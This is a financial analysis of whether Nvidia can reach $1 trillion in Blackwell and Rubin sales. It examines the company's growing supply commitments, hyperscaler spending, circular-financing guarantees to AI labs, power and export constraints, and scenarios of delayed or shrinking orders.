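Nvidia's supply commitments, the purchases and production capacity it has promised to pay suppliers for, have grown much faster than its sales. They were $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to Boardroom Alpha's copy of the company's filing. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* lists them at $119 billion in April 2026 and $279 billion in July, and attributes most of that increase to memory purchases. In November, Shilov reported $390 billion, nearly eight times the total a year earlier. Quarterly revenue doubled over the same period.

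Of the $279 billion, $92 billion was due by the end of January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028 and $88 billion in fiscal 2029. Kress expects a gross margin of 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, so each dollar of sales would cost Nvidia 27 or 28 cents to produce. Based on that margin and those for the two preceding quarters, everything Nvidia expects to sell between August 2026 and January 2028 would cost it about $270 billion. In July it had $32 billion of inventory and $179 billion of commitments due in that period, enough to cover almost four-fifths of that cost. It has since added $111 billion of commitments.

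The match is approximate, because Nvidia has other production costs and will need stock in January 2028 for the following quarter. Kress said in August that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and were heading higher, so part of that quarter's $160 billion increase in commitments probably reflects higher prices for the same memory. Even so, Nvidia seems to have secured most of the supply its forecast requires, and it needs less than that to complete the trillion.

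Supply, not demand, was limiting Nvidia's growth forecast in August, so Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked Huang on that month's call which shortages were worst. Huang didn't rank them but said "our entire supply chain is challenged" (Nvidia's transcript). Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028. In November, she said the supply agreements ran to the end of the decade, Kerravala reports.

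Commitments on this scale are good evidence of what Nvidia expects to sell, since it stands to lose a lot of money if it is wrong. But Nvidia bases them on the same customer forecasts that support the $1 trillion figure, so they are weaker evidence of what customers will buy.

They would also make a fall in orders more expensive. In October 2025, the commitments equaled about ten months of production costs at that quarter's pace, and a year later they equaled about 40 months. If sales merely stopped growing, the supplies Nvidia has agreed to buy would last more than three years. Some of its agreements let it cancel or reschedule before it places firm orders, so it might not have to pay for everything. But writing off a tenth of the $390 billion would cost $39 billion, about half the operating income Nvidia earned in the October quarter.

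*Nvidias dolda miljardrisk* (Colliander, 2026) notes that Nvidia's purchase commitments had grown fortyfold in three years and that its auditor had singled them out as the hardest judgment in its audit. They are hard to judge because a company has to record a loss when it has committed to buy more than it expects to sell, and the size of that loss depends on a forecast of demand.

### Can the customers pay?

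In August, Kress said that capital spending by the top five hyperscalers was expected to reach nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. She did not name the five companies or say whose expectation this was.

The 2026 figure fits the companies' own plans. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) lists planned spending of about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Together they total up to $740 billion, which leaves about $60 billion of the 2026 figure for a fifth company, presumably Oracle.

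The $1.3 trillion is much less certain. It would require an increase of more than 60% in one year, and the hyperscalers usually wait until January or February to give detailed spending plans for the year. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports that the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their operations bring in. Companies of that size can borrow for years, but lenders and shareholders then have more say in how fast they build.

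Nvidia doesn't need the full $1.3 trillion to reach its March figure of $1 trillion. Blackwell and Rubin revenue has to grow by about 44% in 2027. If these products keep their share of the five companies' budgets, and other customers' purchases grow at the same rate, those budgets have to reach about $1.15 trillion.

That share could fall, because the largest customers also design their own AI chips. On the August call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic, in which Nvidia has invested, were also designing chips. Huang replied that many such chips only handle inference for one cloud or service, whereas customers can use Nvidia's systems for every stage of AI work and in any cloud. In *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate*, Morningstar expects the big technology companies to keep looking for alternatives but still considers Nvidia's competitive advantage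 wide. Nvidia's share could also rise, since the company expects to earn much more per gigawatt from Vera Rubin systems than from Blackwell.

Hyperscalers are only some of the buyers. Kress expected the specialized AI clouds, or neoclouds, to end 2026 with 8 gigawatts of capacity, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. She also said that venture capital firms had invested more than $400 billion in AI companies in the first half of 2026, and that about 70% of such funding is spent on computing. Neoclouds and startups depend on outside money far more than Amazon or Microsoft does, and some of that money now comes from Nvidia.

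### The dispute over circular financing

Financing is circular when a supplier gives a customer money or credit and the customer uses it to buy the supplier's goods. The sales are real, but they are weaker evidence of demand, and if the customer fails, the supplier can lose both the financing and future sales. Nvidia supports its customers in several ways.

| Form of support | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|
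| Guarantee for the Ohio campus that OpenAI will use | up to $105 billion | takes effect in stages, the first expected in fiscal 2029 |
| Guarantees of other partners' obligations | $3.5 billion in August 2026, about $13 billion in November | only if the partners default |
| Minimum payments promised to AI clouds | $36 billion | $6 billion in fiscal 2028, the rest later |
| Data center leases that Nvidia expects to pass on | $20 billion | payments from fiscal 2029 |
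| Investments in leading AI labs | nearly $50 billion | already made by August 2026 |
| Further equity investments, including some in other companies | $25 billion | $18 billion due by January 2027 |

Tunguz (2026), an investor, adds up $581 billion of supply commitments, guarantees, leases and equity, including $101 billion of equity in the startups and neoclouds that buy Nvidia's chips. Nearly half of the total, $279 billion, is promised to suppliers and is not customer financing. The equity figure is more relevant to the objection, but shareholdings also gain value without Nvidia investing more cash. Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion of such gains in the first half of fiscal 2027.

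Nvidia's arrangements with OpenAI have changed repeatedly. A September 2025 letter of intent provided for up to $100 billion of support, which Huang described in February 2026 as "never a commitment" (*Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?*, The News International, 2026). In July 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for a 10-gigawatt site in Ohio, along with $350 billion of financing for chips. By late August, Nvidia had cut the proposed guarantee to less than $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026).

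The final agreement covers about 4.25 gigawatts at a campus owned by SB Energy. OpenAI will lease the data centers for 20 years and, with limited exceptions, fill them with Nvidia equipment. Nvidia's guarantee is capped at $105 billion and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia estimates that each generation of equipment on the site could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, and it may extend its support to another 3.8 gigawatts.

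Nvidia's financing guarantees rose from $108.5 billion in August to $118 billion in November. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) explains that Nvidia would pay only if its partners defaulted and other conditions were met. Nvidia had paid nothing by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). That is only mildly reassuring, because the largest guarantee had not yet taken effect.

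The Ohio guarantee, the largest amount in the dispute, has little to do with the $1 trillion. Nvidia expects the first data centers there to be ready in fiscal 2029, which begins on 31 January 2028, a month after the three-year period ends. Some equipment could ship before then, but most of the revenue would come too late to count toward the total. The guarantee is therefore a risk to Nvidia's finances in later years, and it provides almost no evidence about whether the company's 2027 sales depend on its own money.

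**Longer payment terms.** Customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the July quarter, up from 45 the quarter before. At that quarter's sales, 15 extra days means customers owe Nvidia about $16 billion more at any time. Cash flow from operations halved to $24.1 billion even though revenue rose by 18%. Nvidia attributed the drop to taxes and working capital, which includes unpaid customer bills.

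But the 45 days look unusually short. The average was 53 days in October 2025 and 54 the quarter before, and compared with those quarters the rise is only about a week. Nvidia also gave the extended terms to customers with investment-grade credit, for large orders spread over several quarters. The longer terms cost Nvidia money, but they are weak evidence that its customers can't pay.

Kress raised the objection herself in August, saying "we know some will call this circular financing". She argued that the AI labs had proven technology and rapidly growing demand, but lacked the long-term infrastructure contracts and investment-grade financing they would need to secure data centers on their own. She said that Nvidia was not lending to neoclouds and that independent lenders still assessed every project. Nvidia promises to pay them for a minimum part of a data center's capacity, in return for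 a share of the rental revenue above that level. Six investment firms, including BlackRock and Blackstone, were setting up financing platforms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for the labs' data centers.

Her other main argument was that Nvidia's systems are "fungible and durable", so another customer could use them if a lab dropped out. Current rental prices are decent evidence for this. In Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the November call, Kress says customers were renewing some rentals of old Hopper chips at up to twice the original price. Rental prices for the B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, had risen by more than 60% since its launch. Morningstar also takes high rental prices as a sign that labs are short of computing power, and was pleased with Nvidia's explanation of its guarantees.

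Rental prices would probably fall in the same circumstances that made a large lab default, so a guarantee backed by equipment would be less safe when it was needed.

Kress said in August that the labs Nvidia expected to support with its own balance sheet would contribute roughly a quarter of its business the next year, or about $185 billion at the current forecast. In November, she said the main frontier labs would account for about 15% of this year's Data Center revenue, or some $59 billion. The two groups of labs may differ slightly, but the figures imply that labs with Nvidia's backing will supply about two-fifths of its growth in fiscal 2028, which supports the critics' case more strongly than the $118 billion does.

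The nearly $50 billion Nvidia had invested in the labs could pay for at most 5% of the trillion dollars in sales, not a quarter. The labs also spend money on staff, electricity and other companies' chips, and they have their own revenue. Kress said that Anthropic's had reached an annual rate of $81 billion by the end of October.

A crude stress test is to remove these labs' purchases entirely. Customers' forecasts in August implied that Nvidia's revenue would double, to about $848 billion based on the current estimate for fiscal 2027. Subtracting the labs' quarter leaves $636 billion, about $105 billion less than Nvidia now expects to sell. If Blackwell and Rubin bore the whole loss, their three-year total would fall from about $1.13 trillion to $1.03 trillion. The total would stay above $1 trillion only if everyone else still bought as much as they had forecast, which is unlikely because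 the hyperscalers and neoclouds buy many of their systems to rent to the same labs. The cloud industry's $2.5 trillion backlog, which Kress cited in November as a sign of strong demand, also includes contracts with them.

### Buildings, power and export rules

Customers who can pay for the racks may still have nowhere to put them. VectorShift's summary of the November 2025 call lists power as a constraint, along with financing, memory and chip manufacturing. Huang said in August 2026 that companies often had to secure land, power and an empty building two or three years ahead. Most sites for equipment due in 2027 should therefore already be under construction, and a customer that starts looking for a site now will probably be too late.

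Nvidia estimates its revenue per gigawatt at $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, which gives a rough idea of how much new capacity the $1 trillion requires. The $495 billion needed in 2027 would correspond to about 12 gigawatts if it all came from Vera Rubin, or 16 gigawatts if half came from Blackwell. In 2026, Nvidia is on course for about $344 billion from the two generations, mostly Blackwell, which corresponds to around 13 gigawatts. Because Rubin brings in more per gigawatt, Nvidia's revenue could grow by 44% with little or no increase in the power that customers add each year. Reaching the forecast of $627 billion would take between 16 and 20 gigawatts.

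A late data center doesn't always delay Nvidia's revenue, because Nvidia can often record the sale before the racks reach the site, or send them to another customer. Kress said in November that Nvidia charged all customers the same prices and gave priority to those with sites and funding in place. One customer's construction problem therefore costs Nvidia little, but a problem that affects many customers, such as a shortage of transformers or electricians, could delay a large part of its sales.

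Tighter limits on exports to China would do little direct harm to the forecast, because Nvidia has left Chinese data center computing out of it. The larger risk is new restrictions on other countries. Nvidia's sales to government-backed AI projects more than tripled in the year to July 2026, mostly through regional clouds, and the company names customers in Armenia, Malaysia and India. A license requirement can remove a market quickly, as happened with the H20, a chip Nvidia had adapted to the limits on exports to China. Standard Blackwell or Rubin racks would probably be easier to resell. Eastmoney lists new American export rules among the uncertainties facing the company, and in November Nvidia's board set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

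### If a tenth of the systems arrive late

Suppose a tenth of the systems due in 2027, by value, slip into 2028. Nvidia would still sell them, but they would no longer count toward the $1 trillion. The effect depends on how much Nvidia would otherwise have sold. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Assumption for 2027 | 2027 revenue | Three-year total | Lost to the delay | Total after the delay |
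|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current forecast, all Data Center revenue | 656 | 1,214 | 66 | 1,148 |
| Current forecast, without Hopper or stand-alone Vera | 627 | 1,132 | 63 | 1,069 |
| The same, also without $130 billion of Rubin Ultra | 497 | 1,002 | 50 | 952 |
| Just enough to complete the trillion | 495 | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

The second row is closest to Huang's definition if Rubin Ultra counts as Rubin. In that row, the three-year total falls by $63 billion but still passes $1 trillion, and about a fifth of the year's systems would have to slip before Nvidia missed that figure. If Rubin Ultra doesn't count and sells as well as assumed here, almost any delay would cause a miss.

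A short delay would be enough to lose a tenth. Nvidia's sales should be highest at the end of 2027, when Blackwell and Rubin would bring in around $65 billion a month. If every delivery arrived four or five weeks late, the total would fall by about that much. But systems that slip from 2026 into 2027 make 2026 look weaker without changing the three-year total.

### When orders shrank in 2022

Nvidia has gone from shortage to surplus before. Gaming cards were scarce through 2021, and in May 2022 the company forecast revenue of $8.1 billion for the quarter to July. On 8 August it warned that revenue would be $6.7 billion, 17% less. Gaming revenue had fallen by 44% in three months, as consumers spent less and the companies that made and sold the cards cut their purchases. Nvidia also took a charge of about $1.3 billion, mainly for stock and supplies it no longer expected to need. The same share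 of quarterly revenue would now be about $23 billion.

The comparison with AI systems is imperfect. In 2022, unsold gaming cards had piled up with distributors and retailers, and Nvidia's data center revenue still grew slightly that quarter. Today, Kress says customers are using all the Nvidia computing power in the clouds, and rising rental prices support her claim. Large AI customers also plan their purchases much further ahead than people who buy gaming cards. But there are fewer of them, so a change in one customer's plans matters more, and Nvidia has committed to buy far more from its suppliers, relative to its sales, than it had even a year ago. A shortage can also hide excess orders until it ends, as it did with gaming cards.

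If Blackwell and Rubin revenue in 2027 fell short of the forecast by the same 17% as in that quarter, the three-year total would still be about $1.02 trillion. But the 2022 decline lasted longer than one quarter, and by October Nvidia's quarterly revenue was 28% lower than in April. A 28% shortfall for all of 2027 would leave the total at about $950 billion.
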